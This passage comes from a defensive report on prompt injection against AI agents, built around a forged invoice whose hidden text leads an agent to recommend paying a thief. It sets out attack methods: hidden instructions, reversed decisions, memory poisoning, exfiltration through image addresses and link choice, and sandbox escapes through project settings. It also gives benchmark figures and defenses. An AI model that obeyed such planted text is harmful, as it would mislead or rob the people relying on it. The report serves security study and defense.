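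An agent that resists every attack in one test may still fail against a new kind of attack. Heaton (2026) reports in *The safety number that was zero until someone tried* that commissioned testers of Claude Code's automatic approval mode had no success in 720 attempts, but that in August 2026 the researcher Johann Rehberger succeeded in roughly 60–80% of a small sample without telling the model to do anything harmful.

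### The chance of at least one success

Even if each hostile document is unlikely to mislead an agent, the chance that at least one does grows with the number the agent reads. If each document misleads the agent with probability p, independently of the others, then all n documents fail with probability (1 − p)^n, and at least one succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^n.

If each hostile document independently has a 0.1% chance of succeeding, the chance that at least one of 1,000 succeeds is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%. Harmless documents don't count toward the 1,000, so a company that receives 1,000 invoices a year, three of them from thieves, has a yearly risk of about 0.3% at that rate.

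The table compares the formula with measured results. It includes figures for Claude Opus 4.5 from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* and for Claude Opus 4.6 from VentureBeat. The Opus 4.6 figures are for a graphical interface without added safeguards.

| Model and date of figures | Source | One attempt | Number of attempts | Measured | Formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
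| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | The Decoder | 4.7% | 10 | 33.6% | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | The Decoder | 4.7% | 100 | 63% | 99% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | VentureBeat | 17.8% | 200 | 78.6% | Nearly 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, May 2026 | Anthropic | About 0.1% | 100 | 5–6% | 9.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, July 2026 | Anthropic | 0.5% | 15 | 5.5% | 7.2% |
| Claude Opus 5, July 2026 | Anthropic | 0.2% | 15 | 2.0% | 3.0% |
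| GPT-5.6 Sol, July 2026 | Anthropic | 3.1% | 15 | 20.0% | 38% |

For Opus 4.7, the formula gives 9.5% for 100 attempts, well above the measured 5–6%. Rounding could explain much of that gap, since a true rate of 0.06% per attempt, which rounds to 0.1%, would give almost 6%. But rounding cannot explain the gap for Opus 4.5, where the formula gives 99% and the measured rate is 63%. Treating attempts as independent is only an approximation, and it overstates the risk from repeated attempts in all these tests.

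The main reason is that a benchmark's average combines easy targets with hard ones. Anthropic tested Opus 5 on 14 scenarios in which the model operated a computer through its screen, with 200 attempts at each. With extended thinking, the success rate was 0.54%, or about 15 successes in total. All of them came from one scenario, where the rate was therefore about 7.5%. If every scenario had been equally vulnerable, the formula would predict at least one success in about nine of them.

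A company's invoice reader is one such scenario. Its rate could be close to zero or many times the published average, and the company can't tell which without testing its own instructions, tools and documents.

Repeated attempts can also succeed more often than the formula predicts. Rahman and Kim wrote five versions of their checksum attack and found that a randomly chosen one worked on GPT-4o 52% of the time. An attacker who tried two different versions would succeed at least once 82% of the time, and one who tried three would succeed 96% of the time, compared with 77% and 89% under the formula. The rates are higher because the attacker uses a different version each time, so a version that always fails uses up only one attempt.

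### Scanning tool output

A scanner reads a tool's output before the model does, and blocks or flags anything that looks like an attack. In Claude Code and Claude Cowork, tool calls pass through software that can inspect the results, and Anthropic says a small, fast model is enough to do this. Anthropic also advises companies to scan results from network-enabled tools as rigorously as webpages. A company that took this wording literally might exempt an offline PDF extractor, even though strangers write the PDFs it reads.

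Munirathinam, who develops the open-source scanner prompt-shield, tested it on 8,276 attacks from three outside collections. A version that relied on matching known patterns caught 64.0% of the attacks in one collection, 55.2% in another and 85.2% in the third. It caught about 92% of open attempts to override the model's instructions, but only 35–45% of subtler attacks that avoided the usual keywords.

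A fuller version, tested on 50 invented business documents, caught 22 of the 30 that contained attacks. Its published scores imply that it also flagged two of the 20 harmless ones. These are small tests by the tool's own developer, and they are weak evidence of how the scanner would perform on a particular company's mail.

Scanners do much worse when the attacker knows how they work. One of Munirathinam's detectors, which compares text with known attacks while allowing for synonyms, caught 19 of 20 attacks at first, but none after the attacker rewrote them to exploit gaps in its list of synonyms. Combining detectors can help. Another detector missed every attack that was too short for it to analyze, but the full set of detectors caught all 20.

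Rahman and Kim had better results when they used GPT-4o mini as a detector and gave it a list of ways a page might try to extract a secret. It caught all 80 of their disguised attacks and flagged none of the clean pages. The same model had leaked the token in 62.5% of attempts when it was working as the agent, so a separate check can catch attacks that an agent misses while doing its task. Rahman and Kim describe the perfect score as an upper limit because they wrote the detector's instructions with these attacks in mind.

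False alarms matter because most documents are harmless. Suppose 10 of a company's 10,000 invoices are hostile. Munirathinam cites a 0.5% false-alarm rate for PromptSentinel-X, another detector, on test data similar to its training data. At that rate, the company would get about 50 false alarms and at most 10 correct ones. Adding the synonym detector to prompt-shield raised its false-alarm rate from 0.9% to 3.8% on harmless text chosen to resemble attacks. If the rate on the invoices were 3.8%, a clerk would have about 380 false alarms to review.

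Anthropic's scanners, also called probes, reduced successful attacks on Opus 5 in a coding test from 0.56% of attempts to 0.18%. The number of scenarios with at least one success fell from 13 of 40 to 4. For Claude Mythos 5, the success rate fell only slightly, from 0.45% to 0.41%, and the number of vulnerable scenarios rose from 8 to 11. In Anthropic's earlier browser tests, improved safeguards cut the success rate against Claude Opus 4.5 from 8.0% to 1.4%, compared with 7.6% under the previous safeguards.

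The Opus 5 system card also reports no successful attacks in 129 browser scenarios, with ten attempts at each, when the model ran with thinking and Anthropic's strongest safeguards. Those safeguards also include a classifier that blocks dangerous actions, so the result can't be attributed to scanning alone. By the formula for repeated attempts, if the true success rate were 0.23% per attempt, all 1,290 attempts would still fail about 5% of the time. The result is therefore consistent with a small success rate for attacks like these, and it sets no limit on the rate for other kinds of attack.

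Some detectors give the agent a substitute task and check whether the document diverts it from that task. Chang and colleagues describe an invoice containing an instruction to forward the invoice to an attacker only if the user asks to pay it. A substitute task that never mentions payment would not trigger that instruction. A scanner can find evidence of an attack, but a clean result doesn't establish that an invoice can be trusted.

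### Marking tool output as data

Developers can mark tool output more clearly. Munirathinam describes spotlighting, a technique from Hines and colleagues that surrounds outside text with special delimiters or transforms it so that the model can recognize it. Marking text doesn't block it, so the technique produces no false alarms in the usual sense, and it takes little compute.

Rahman and Kim tested a simple form of marking on Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta. The model leaked the token in 38.8% of attempts when the hostile page was in a separate input channel, compared with 21.2% when everything shared one channel. Results from identical tests elsewhere in the study varied by about 13 points, so the difference does not show that marking increased leaks. It also gives no sign that marking helped, which fits Ye and colleagues' finding that style can outweigh a marker.

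A developer can also add a written warning. When Rahman and Kim told GPT-4o not to sign, encode, log, append or transmit the token "in any form", leaks fell from 31.9% to zero in 120 attempts. When the warning listed the same actions but omitted "in any form", the rate was 48.8%. A defense that depends on one phrase may fail when the attacker or the task changes.

A model that disregarded everything in tool output would resist these attacks but could not do its job. An agent that reads invoices, for example, has to rely on the invoice for at least the order number, the amount and the account. Wang and colleagues found that many defenses score well on existing benchmarks by suppressing information from the agent's surroundings, but fail on tasks that depend on that information. None of the eight defenses they tested combined strong protection, usefulness and speed.

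Marking text preserves an accurate record of where it came from. The model may ignore this record, but ordinary software outside the model can use it to limit what the agent does next.

### Training the model to resist

Developers also train models on example attacks so that the models learn to ignore them. SecAlign, a method published in 2025, does this with a version of Llama 3.1 8B. In Rahman and Kim's test, a standard command to ignore previous instructions worked on the original model in all 20 attempts and on the SecAlign version in none. But the SecAlign version still leaked the token in 32.5% of attempts when the request looked like part of the task. Its developers had trained it for text tasks and did not intend it to protect secrets while using tools.

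Newer commercial models resist attacks much better. With extended thinking and no added safeguards, the attack success rate in Anthropic's coding test fell from 7.03% for Claude Opus 4.8 to 0.56% for Opus 5. In the browser test, it fell from 31.5% to 3.70%. However, the automated attacker in the coding test had practiced on earlier models, so one that could practice on Opus 5 might do better.

A model that resists attacks in one kind of task may not resist them in another. Attacks on Claude Mythos 5 succeeded in 0.45% of coding attempts but in 29.7% of browser attempts without safeguards. VentureBeat reports that Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a coding environment, but that some succeeded in a graphical interface. A company choosing a model to read invoices should therefore look for tests on documents, and preferably run its own.

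OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) describes an automated attacker that improves through self-play and helps the company find weaknesses in its models before release. OpenAI says its latest models already score too well on the commonly used tests for the results to reveal much. An attacker that keeps improving can make the tests harder again.

Ye and colleagues argue that current training mostly teaches models to recognize familiar attacks rather than to track who wrote a piece of text. If so, each new style of attack needs new training, and the model may also mistake legitimate requests, such as a user's own request to upload a file, for attacks. The recent drop in attack success rates doesn't show whether this argument is right, because better recognition of attacks and better tracking of who wrote the text would both lower those rates.

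Protection in a finished product may also come from something other than the model. Rahman and Kim tried their disguised requests on ChatGPT, and none of 48 attempts worked, although the same kinds of page had fooled GPT-4o through OpenAI's API. They could not tell whether the product used a different model, a scanner or stricter instructions. A company building its own agent on the API can't assume it will get the same protection.

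A model that ignored every command in an invoice could still be misled by false data in it. If the invoice includes the supplier's claim about a phone call, the model has to decide whether to believe it, and training cannot give the model call records that the company never put in its context.

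## What can go wrong when the whole agent is offline and read-only

The company in the invoice example could isolate the whole agent instead of just the extractor. Suppose it runs the model on its own computer, inside the same sandbox. None of the agent's tools can write a file or open a connection, and the agent keeps no memory between invoices. Its only output is a recommendation, shown as plain text on the clerk's screen.

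If the sandbox works, this design prevents most of the harm described so far. The invoices no longer go to the company that runs the model. A hostile invoice can't make the agent send e-mail, change a supplier's record or delete a file, because the agent has no tool for it. The invoice also can't affect the agent's later work, because the agent has no memory. Chang and colleagues describe an invoice with an instruction to save a rule in the agent's memory to send a copy of every future invoice to an attacker. That attack would fail here because the agent couldn't save the rule or send e-mail.

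A hostile file can still crash the extractor and delay payments, and the clerk can carry information out of the sandbox by copying the answer into an e-mail. The answer can also be false, and people disagree about whether that is a security problem.

### The argument that nothing remains

The UT Austin slides argue that hostile text can do harm only through a sink, meaning anything an agent can use to change or disclose something. They list the shell, files, the network, Git and GitHub, and cloud services as sinks. An agent without any sinks could therefore be wrong about everything it reads and do no damage. The slides advise letting sandboxed, reversible work run freely.

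The slides support this with programmer Simon Willison's "lethal trifecta" rule. An attacker can steal data through an agent only if the agent has private data, untrusted content and a way to communicate with the outside. The isolated invoice agent lacks the third, so the theft fails. This reasoning is sound, but it applies only to theft.

Meta has a similar rule, the Agents Rule of Two, which aims to prevent data theft, forced actions and system disruption. The rule doesn't cover misinformation in an agent's response, which Meta's guidance classes as a "lower consequence" outcome, according to the copy in docs.rs' *rho-cli 0.1.25*, the documentation for a software package.

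### Whether the reader is a sink

An offline, read-only agent can still cause harm if somebody acts on its answer. If an outsider's text leads the agent to recommend paying an invoice, a clerk may pay it, even though the agent has no payment tool. This is a loss of integrity, because the outsider has altered the company's decision.

Chang and colleagues count an agent's final response as one of its actions. In one of their examples, a user asks for a summary of a $500 invoice, and hidden text leads the agent to report a total of $50. The agent takes only the actions needed for the request, reading the file and writing a summary.

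The slides' advice also supports treating the clerk as a sink. They recommend the most scrutiny for actions that reach the outside world and can't be undone, and a payment to a thief is one of these. They also recommend reviewing outputs before they cross a trust boundary. Their list of sinks suits programmers, who can inspect and reverse a coding agent's edits.

A reader should count as a sink only when an outsider can influence the answer and the reader will act on it without checking the facts another way. If every reader counted, every search result and newspaper would be a security risk, and the term would not help anyone decide what to protect. If the clerk only wants to know what an old, settled invoice was for, a false summary does little harm and Meta's ranking is reasonable. If the clerk uses the answer to approve a payment, a false summary can cause a loss as large as the payment.

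### Tests of reversed decisions

Niu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Evaluating Claw-like Agent Security Through a Computer-Systems Lens*, tested whether hidden text could make an agent misreport a decision recorded in a document. Their benchmark covers OpenClaw and two related agents. In 20 of its tasks, an honest user asks the agent to read a document, such as an audit memo or a response to a paper's reviewers, that records a decision such as a rejection. A hidden footer instructs the agent to report the opposite and not to mention the instruction. A simple matching program counts the attack as successful if the agent reports the attacker's version.

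These are 20 of a set of 100 prompt injection tasks. In the other 80, the attacker wants the agent to take an action, such as sending a draft, deleting the wrong file or revealing a password in an e-mail. An offline, read-only agent couldn't do any of those things. But reversing a decision requires only that the agent read a document and give an answer, so isolation would not prevent it.

The researchers ran five models on three platforms. OpenClaw is the standard version. NemoClaw runs the agent's main program and its tools under separate user accounts, and SeClaw adds defenses, including a sandbox and a filter for incoming documents. The table shows how often attacks succeeded across all 100 tasks.

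| Model | OpenClaw | NemoClaw | SeClaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1-Codex | 65% | 63% | 32% |
| GPT-5.4 | 61% | 67% | 26% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 67% | 62% | 73% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 58% | 49% | 71% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 17% | 17% | 23% |

The rate for reversed decisions alone could be higher or lower than these figures. Niu and colleagues list reversed decisions among the attacks that still worked on the Gemini models in SeClaw. SeClaw's document filter should help with three of the five kinds of task, including reversed decisions, but the attack success rate on those three was only 6 points lower than on OpenClaw. NemoClaw's separate accounts made almost no difference. The average attack success rate across the five models was 51.6%, compared with 53.6% on OpenClaw. None of these agents was offline, so the results show that the attack can work on capable models, but not how often it would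 work on an isolated agent.

In *Poisoning the Watchtower*, Pandey and Bhujang (2026) studied a case closer to the isolated agent, in which a model has no tools and can only advise a security analyst about log entries. Attackers write parts of those entries, such as the username they try to log in with. In each test, GPT-4o mini, an older and smaller model, read 120 synthetic entries recording attacks. When the entries included a false claim of authority, the model labeled 68% of the attacks benign. When it summarized the entries, text imitating the end of the log and a final verdict led it to omit or play down 96% of the attacks. Restricting the model to fixed phrases lowered that figure to 38%.

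In these tests, openly telling the model to ignore its instructions never changed a label, and injected text made to look encoded had no effect on the summaries. The 96% figure therefore reflects what the attacker wrote, not a tendency of the model to overlook attacks on its own.

More capable models can make similar mistakes. In *ALIBI*, Choi, Jung and colleagues (2026) asked three models to judge programs from a description of each file's contents. Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly identified 35 of 50 malicious programs. When the researchers added a false explanation of each program's suspicious features, without changing what the program did, Gemini called 30 of those 35 benign.

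Neither GPT-5.5 Pro nor Claude Opus 4.7 classified any of the 35 programs as benign. GPT-5.5 Pro gave 25 of them a milder verdict than malicious, and Claude Opus 4.7 gave 15. The milder verdict was usually "suspicious", which could lead an analyst to put off examining them. But Choi and colleagues compared these verdicts with Gemini's original ones, and GPT-5.5 Pro rated nine programs suspicious with or without the false explanation, so the attack did not cause all of the milder verdicts.

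Hidden text can also reverse decisions about scientific papers. *When Reject Turns into Accept* (2025) tests 15 kinds of attack on 13 models, using 200 real submissions. The highest rate of reversed decisions was about 86%, among the open-source models.

### The hostile invoice and a deceived clerk

Suppose the thief sends the forged Harrow Paper invoice, now for $2,300, to the isolated agent. The extractor returns the new bank account and the two hidden sentences about a confirming phone call. The account differs from the one on file, so the model would otherwise recommend holding the invoice, but the hidden sentences lead it to accept the new account and recommend payment. The clerk sees "pay", with a note that the order and price match and the bank details are confirmed.

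Every technical control held, but the company still loses $2,300.

A thief could have deceived the clerk without any agent, since the clerk might have read the visible claim about a phone call and believed it, as the model did. The agent may prevent some fraud, because it can compare every account number with the one on file, which a busy clerk might not do. To judge the agent fairly, the company has to compare the risk of fraud with the agent to the risk the clerk already faced without it.

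#### Text the clerk would not see

The clerk would probably discover the fraud if the thief's white text were visible. The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference's use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026) reports that the organizers of NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, hid instructions in papers to catch reviewers who gave the papers to chatbots. One reviewer, Sören Auer, saw the instructions because he had converted a PDF to a Word document. He thought the paper's authors had hidden them there and at first rejected the paper.

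Hidden instructions also appear in ordinary documents. *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening* (2026) found them in about 1% of real résumés, and general-purpose detectors had limited success in identifying them. *ResumeShield* (2026) reports that the study covered about 200,000 résumés. It also reports that such instructions had become more common over the previous one to two years, and that some applicants hid them by matching the text color to the background, as the thief did.

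#### The same error in many files

Clerks have different habits and suspicions, so a story that deceives one may not deceive another. But wording that deceives a model may work on many invoices, and at other companies that use the same model with similar instructions. In the malware tests, Choi and colleagues did not adjust their prepared false explanation after seeing the model's answers, yet it changed Gemini's verdict on most of the programs. A company that replaces ten clerks with one agent may make fewer mistakes overall but be more exposed to a single successful trick.

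#### Misplaced confidence in the summary

People sometimes pass on a model's output without noticing that someone has tampered with it. The organizers of ICML 2026, a machine learning conference, hid instructions in every submitted PDF telling a language model to include two particular phrases in its review. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) reports that most models followed such instructions over 80% of the time in tests before the submission deadline. The organizers then found 795 reviews showing signs of the trick, from 506 reviewers who had agreed not to use language models.

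The organizers say the method may have caught only the most careless users, so the results do not show how often an attentive reader would be fooled. The phrases were also harmless and easier to miss than a wrong decision. Even so, hundreds of experts submitted text that someone else had partly chosen. A clerk who reads that the bank details are confirmed has less reason to check the account number than one who sees only the invoice.

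### Random error and error an outsider can choose

A skeptic could accept all this and still call it ordinary unreliability. Models also make mistakes about documents that contain no attack, so people should check the models' answers either way.

Some tests on paper reviewing support this view. In *Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Generated Reviews of Scientific Publications*, Keuper (2025) found that simple hidden instructions could raise acceptance to 100%, but many models already favored acceptance more than 95% of the time. In a test on GPT-4o with two papers, described in *Publish to Perish* (2025), a hidden prompt had no demonstrable effect on the ratings, which already averaged 8 and 8.3 without it. In *When Your Reviewer is an LLM* (2025), a hidden request for a positive review raised the average rating of 1,441 papers by only about 0.35, to 7.21.

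These results show that an attacker gains little when the model already gives the answer the attacker wants, so a test has to include the original document for comparison. *ResumeShield*, for example, counts an attack as successful only if it changes the outcome for the applicant.

In the malware tests, Choi and colleagues began with programs that Gemini had called malicious, so some verdicts might have changed by chance on a second attempt. But when they openly told Gemini to call the programs benign, none of the 35 verdicts changed to benign. The false explanation changed 30, and 29 when they later repeated the test. Chance can't explain a difference that large, and an attacker could rely on getting a similar result.

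The ICML test also rules out chance. The organizers drew each pair of phrases from a list of 170,000, so the probability of choosing any particular pair was less than one in ten billion.

An error that an attacker chooses does more damage than a random one because it happens where the attacker profits. Suppose the invoice agent checks 1,000 invoices a year, three of them forged, and gets 1% wrong at random. It would make ten mistakes a year on average but recommend paying a forged invoice only about once in 33 years. If hidden text made it recommend paying 60% of the forgeries, the company would pay 1.8 of them a year on average. The agent's overall error rate would rise only from 1.0% to about 1.2%, so a company that monitored accuracy alone might not notice.

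Running the model several times and taking the most common answer can remove many random errors, but it helps much less against an attack that works nearly every time. In the malware tests, checking the answer with a different model would have helped more, since neither GPT-5.5 Pro nor Claude Opus 4.7 called any of the programs benign. But another attack might deceive all three models.

Telling the model to be skeptical gives only partial protection. When Choi and colleagues told Gemini to treat a file's claims about itself as unverified, the number of programs it called benign fell from 29 to 15. They recommend having ordinary software check such claims and report to the model which ones it could verify. In the invoice example, software could compare the account number with the one on file and show the clerk any difference, whatever the model recommended.

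An outsider can exploit a model's consistent bias without having chosen it. If a model approves almost every paper, an author with a weak paper benefits without hiding any text in it. Removing hidden text would not fix this, so the organizers would need a better model or a human reviewer.

The distinction matters most when an outsider can write part of the input and gains from a particular answer, and less when nobody outside can influence the input, as when an agent summarizes a clerk's own notes. Injected text also changes close decisions more easily. *Prompt Injection in Automated Résumé Screening with Large Language Models* (2026) found that it had the most effect when candidates had similar qualifications and few of them used it. The advantage shrank quickly as more candidates used it, because they were competing for the same places. Invoices don't compete this way, so one thief's success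 doesn't make the next thief's attack less effective.

An independent check can catch the fraud whether the agent made a random mistake or followed the thief's instructions. For example, the clerk can call Harrow Paper on the number already on file before paying any new account.

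## How an agent's output has effects outside the sandbox

The clerk who calls Harrow Paper can stop a bad payment because a person makes the payment. Programs also use an agent's output, and many act on it before anyone reads it. For example, an editor may load a settings file that the agent wrote, or a browser may fetch a picture in the agent's answer. These programs run outside the sandbox, with their own permissions.

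### The confinement problem

The difficulty long predates language models. In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) considered a customer who runs somebody else's program on private data. The computer already stops the program from opening files it has no permission to read. Lampson asked how to stop the program from passing on the data it is allowed to read, and called this the confinement problem.

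The program could save the data and return it when its owner next ran the program, or write the data to a file that the owner could open. It could also encode the data in the bill for its services, since the owner gets a copy. Lampson estimated that restricting the form of the bill would reduce this leak to a few bits or tens of bits. A bill of anything from $0.00 to $10.23 has 1,024 possible values, so it can carry 10 bits, enough for a three-digit number. The program could also vary how heavily it used the computer, and another program could read the message from changes in the computer's speed.

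Lampson called the saved data and files storage channels. The bill is a legitimate channel, because the program is supposed to produce it, and the changes in speed are a covert channel, because nobody intended them to carry information. He proposed that a confined program should keep no memory between runs, that any untrusted program it calls should also be confined, and that the customer should determine everything the program puts into its legitimate and covert channels. Course slides from Portland State University (2007) quote a 1975 reply by Lipner, who thought the storage and legitimate channels could be closed with little overhead but that closing the covert ones would slow the system unreasonably. Lampson's less demanding alternative was to limit how much a covert channel could carry.

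An agent's answer is a legitimate way for information to leave the sandbox, and a company can't block it without making the agent useless. The company can, however, limit what the answer contains. If the agent can only choose between "pay" and "hold", its answer carries one bit, which is too little to include a bank account number that would fit easily in a paragraph of free text.

Lampson let the output reach the customer, who already had the data. An agent's output often goes further, to a browser, an editor or an outside service. His rule about called programs suggests that each of these should be either trustworthy enough to handle the output or restricted in what it can do with it.

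He also observed that wrong results leave a program's customer with evidence, while a leak usually leaves none. The company will eventually find out about a misdirected payment when Harrow Paper asks for its money, but it may never find out that someone copied its invoices.

### Files that trusted programs run or load

A coding agent's sandbox normally lets it write inside the project folder. Some files in that folder are settings that determine which programs an editor or another development tool starts, and those tools often run outside the sandbox. An agent misled by a hostile README can therefore stay inside the sandbox and write a settings file that causes the editor to run a command with the developer's full permissions.

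The most common problem in Pillar's research was agent output that had effects outside the sandbox. Cohen and colleagues reported seven findings in July 2026 and grouped them into four failure modes.

| Product | Failure mode | What went wrong | Vendor's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor | Project settings that act as code | A Python extension ran an interpreter that the agent had modified | Fixed |
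| Cursor | Project settings that act as code | A Git extension ran a helper chosen by the project's Git settings | Fixed in version 3.0.0 |
| Cursor | Project settings that act as code | Cursor ran commands from a settings file without the sandbox | Fixed in version 3.0.0 |
| Antigravity | Project settings that act as code | The editor ran a task that the agent had written | Accepted as valid, severity lowered |
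| Antigravity | A list of forbidden operations | The list omitted some macOS features | Accepted as valid, severity lowered |
| Codex CLI | Approval by command name | An approved Git command had side effects | Fixed in version 0.95.0, bounty paid |
| Codex, Cursor, Gemini CLI | Background services outside the sandbox | The agents could reach Docker's service | Fixed |

Strengthening the sandbox would not have prevented the four failures that involved project settings, because the agent wrote only to files it had permission to change. Even a virtual machine would have had the same weakness if it shared the project folder with an editor running outside it.

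Google lowered the severity of both Antigravity reports because an attacker would first have to deceive the developer or get them to trust a repository (a shared project folder) containing hidden instructions. A severity rating can reasonably take such a condition into account, but this one is not much of an obstacle, because developers open other people's repositories every day and reading unfamiliar code is one of the main uses of a coding agent. Citing the news site Neowin, The Next Web's *Researchers escaped four top AI coding agents’ sandboxes without ever breaking them* says that Google did not patch either flaw.

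Anthropic has changed Claude Code to read a project's settings only after the user agrees to trust the folder. This protects users from settings that come with a repository they decline to trust, but not from a new settings file that a misled agent writes after they accept the folder.

Cohen and colleagues recommend requiring approval whenever an agent creates or changes a file that can start a program outside the sandbox. They also recommend running the programs that read such files under the agent's restrictions, and recording whether the user, the repository or the agent created each file. Restricting those programs is more dependable than requiring approval, which works best when it applies to only a few files.

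Pillar sells a product that tracks which files an agent wrote and which programs outside the sandbox then used them, so it has a commercial interest in the problem. However, the vendors fixed five of the seven findings and Google accepted the other two as valid, so the flaws are not in serious doubt.

The invoice agent has no tool for writing files, but someone might save its output. If the accounts department exports the results to a spreadsheet, the spreadsheet program may treat certain text as a formula. Suppliers control the text of the item descriptions, so a supplier could put a formula in one. The export should mark the description cells as plain text so that the program displays their contents instead of calculating them.

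#### Memory carried into later sessions

Some files an agent writes can affect its own later sessions. Anthropic warns that a growing share of an agent's context persists between sessions. This includes saved memories, the working files of scheduled agents, and `CLAUDE.md`, a file of standing instructions that Claude Code loads when it starts. If an attacker's text gets into any of these, the agent reads it again in every later session.

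Suppose the invoice agent keeps notes on its suppliers, and the forged invoice leads it to write that Harrow Paper has confirmed a new bank account. The thief's next invoice needs no hidden text, so a scanner would find nothing suspicious. The note may also be more persuasive than the original sentence because it is in the agent's own style, and Ye and colleagues found that models rely heavily on style to judge where a text came from.

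Anthropic expects that scanning saved context at the start of a session will have to become more common. Such a scanner would have trouble detecting a false but ordinary statement, as would a scanner that reads invoices. Lampson's rule against memory is a stronger defense, and the company processing the invoices can follow it by giving the agent a clean context for each one. If the agent needs notes, a clerk can approve each note before the software saves it. The software should also record which invoice each note came from, so the company can delete every note from any invoice that turns out to be hostile.

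### Answers that load images or links

Chat programs usually display an answer as formatted text, which can include pictures. To show a picture stored on another server, the browser sends that server the picture's full web address, which can contain extra text. If a misled model puts private data in the address, the browser sends the data to whoever runs the server, even though the agent had no tool that could send anything.

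#### EchoLeak

The best-known case is EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers employees' questions using their e-mail, files and chats. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) describes how the research group Aim Labs found it. Only employees could use Copilot, but anyone could e-mail them. When an employee who had received such an e-mail later asked Copilot a question, it might retrieve the e-mail along with internal documents. Instructions in the e-mail could lead the model to put sensitive information from its context into the address of an image. The employee's browser would fetch the image as soon as the answer appeared, without a click.

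Microsoft had several defenses against this, and each had a gap. A classifier for detecting injected instructions failed to flag the e-mail. A filter removed outside links from answers but missed some ways of writing them. The page also had a content security policy, which lists the sites the browser may load images from. The policy blocked the attacker's server but allowed a Microsoft Teams service that would fetch an address on request, so the data could reach the attacker through that service.

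*EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reports that Aim Labs told Microsoft about the flaw in January 2025 and that Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May, before the public disclosure on June 11. INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, lists its severity as 9.3 out of 10 (*CVE-2025-32711*, 2025). Ravia writes that Microsoft confirmed no customers were affected, but that, as far as Aim Labs knows, customers' administrators had no setting that could have prevented the attack.

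Ravia calls EchoLeak the first attack of its kind that needed no click. The attacker only had to send an e-mail and wait for a question that led Copilot to retrieve it. According to Ravia, earlier attacks either needed the user to direct the chatbot to a hostile page or could obtain only limited kinds of data. The underlying weakness was at least two years older than EchoLeak. In Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*, Rehberger recalls reporting a zero-click leak in ChatGPT to OpenAI in early 2023. He reported the same problem in Microsoft's Bing Chat, and Microsoft restricted image loading there that May.

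#### Messages and link previews

In May 2026, Willison described a leak in Microsoft Copilot Cowork, an agent that could e-mail its own user without approval. The e-mails could contain external images, so opening one could send data to an attacker even though the message went only to the user. Microsoft has also fixed a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, described in its *CVE-2026-42824*, that let an unauthorized attacker obtain information over a network.

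A link can have the same effect as an image if the program that displays it fetches the page to show a preview. PromptArmor, a security company, warns that messaging apps do this automatically and that the agent OpenClaw is exposed by default when people use it through Telegram. Developers can prevent this in Slack, where a program can turn off previews for the messages it posts (Rehberger, cited in Willison, 2024).

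The simplest fix is to display answers as plain text, as the isolated invoice agent does, so that the clerk's browser has no picture to fetch. If an answer needs pictures, the application can supply them from its own server and block all other addresses. Reddy and Gujral also recommend strict limits on image sources, but EchoLeak shows that every permitted source needs checking for services that forward requests. Plain text does not stop a clerk from copying a hostile link into a browser, but the clerk has to take that step and has a chance to notice something is wrong.

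### A safeguard for web addresses

An agent that browses the web has to load addresses, so displaying its output as plain text is not a sufficient defense. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) explains why the company did not rely on a list of trusted sites. Many reputable sites redirect visitors elsewhere, so an address on a trusted site can lead to an attacker's server. A short list also produces frequent warnings, which users learn to click through.

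OpenAI instead checks the exact address:

1. A crawler, a program that explores the public web, builds an index of addresses without access to anyone's conversations or accounts.
2. When an agent is about to load an address automatically, software looks for that address in the index.
3. If the address is there, the agent loads it. If not, the software tells the agent to try another site or asks the user to decide, with a warning that the address may contain information from the conversation.

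A URL that was already public, independently of the conversation, is unlikely to contain the user's private data. The index of public URLs would not normally include one made up during the conversation to carry such data, even on a reputable site.

OpenAI claims only that the safeguard prevents an agent from quietly leaking user data through the address itself. The safeguard does not verify that a page is accurate or free of hostile instructions, or stop a site from trying to deceive the user. If the invoice agent looked up Harrow Paper on a public webpage written by the thief, the safeguard would let the page load.

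#### Leaks through the choice of page

Rehberger, writing in Embrace The Red, considers the safeguard a significant improvement but notes that small leaks remain possible. OpenAI's accompanying paper also acknowledges this. Someone who runs a large website may have many pages in the index and can learn something from which ones an agent loads. If the agent chooses among k pages, each choice carries up to log₂ k bits. With 36 pages, one for each letter and digit, each choice can reveal a single character, or about 5.2 bits. With 4,096 pages, it can reveal 12 bits.

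This is close to Lampson's covert channel, and Rehberger's remedy resembles Lampson's idea of limiting the channel's capacity. He proposes that an agent not load the same address twice in a session, or that the software cache each page so that a repeat visit sends no new request. Either measure would make the leak slower or smaller without removing it. He also points out that the check works only if every product uses it. OpenAI's earlier version was missing from its macOS and iOS apps.

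Willison describes a July 2026 case in which a hostile site could learn about a user from the links Claude chose to follow. Claude's web-fetching tool would load only addresses that the user had entered, that a search had returned, or that appeared in pages it had already fetched. Researcher Ayush Paul, who found the flaw, obtained a user's name, home city and employer in a test. Anthropic closed the gap by stopping the tool from following links found in fetched pages.

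#### Turning the routes off

OpenAI also offers a stricter setting, Lockdown Mode, for people at higher risk. It disables features including images in answers, file downloads, and the agent mode that browses and acts for the user, according to Privacy Guides' *ChatGPT Adds Lockdown Mode for Protection Against Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026). It also limits web browsing to previously saved (cached) pages. These restrictions don't depend on a model recognizing an attack.

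Willison approves of the design but infers from its existence that ChatGPT's normal settings do not robustly protect against a determined attacker. OpenAI's help page *Lockdown Mode* says that hostile text in an uploaded file could still affect the accuracy of an answer. If a clerk uploaded the forged invoice, ChatGPT could therefore still recommend paying it.

### Permitted network destinations

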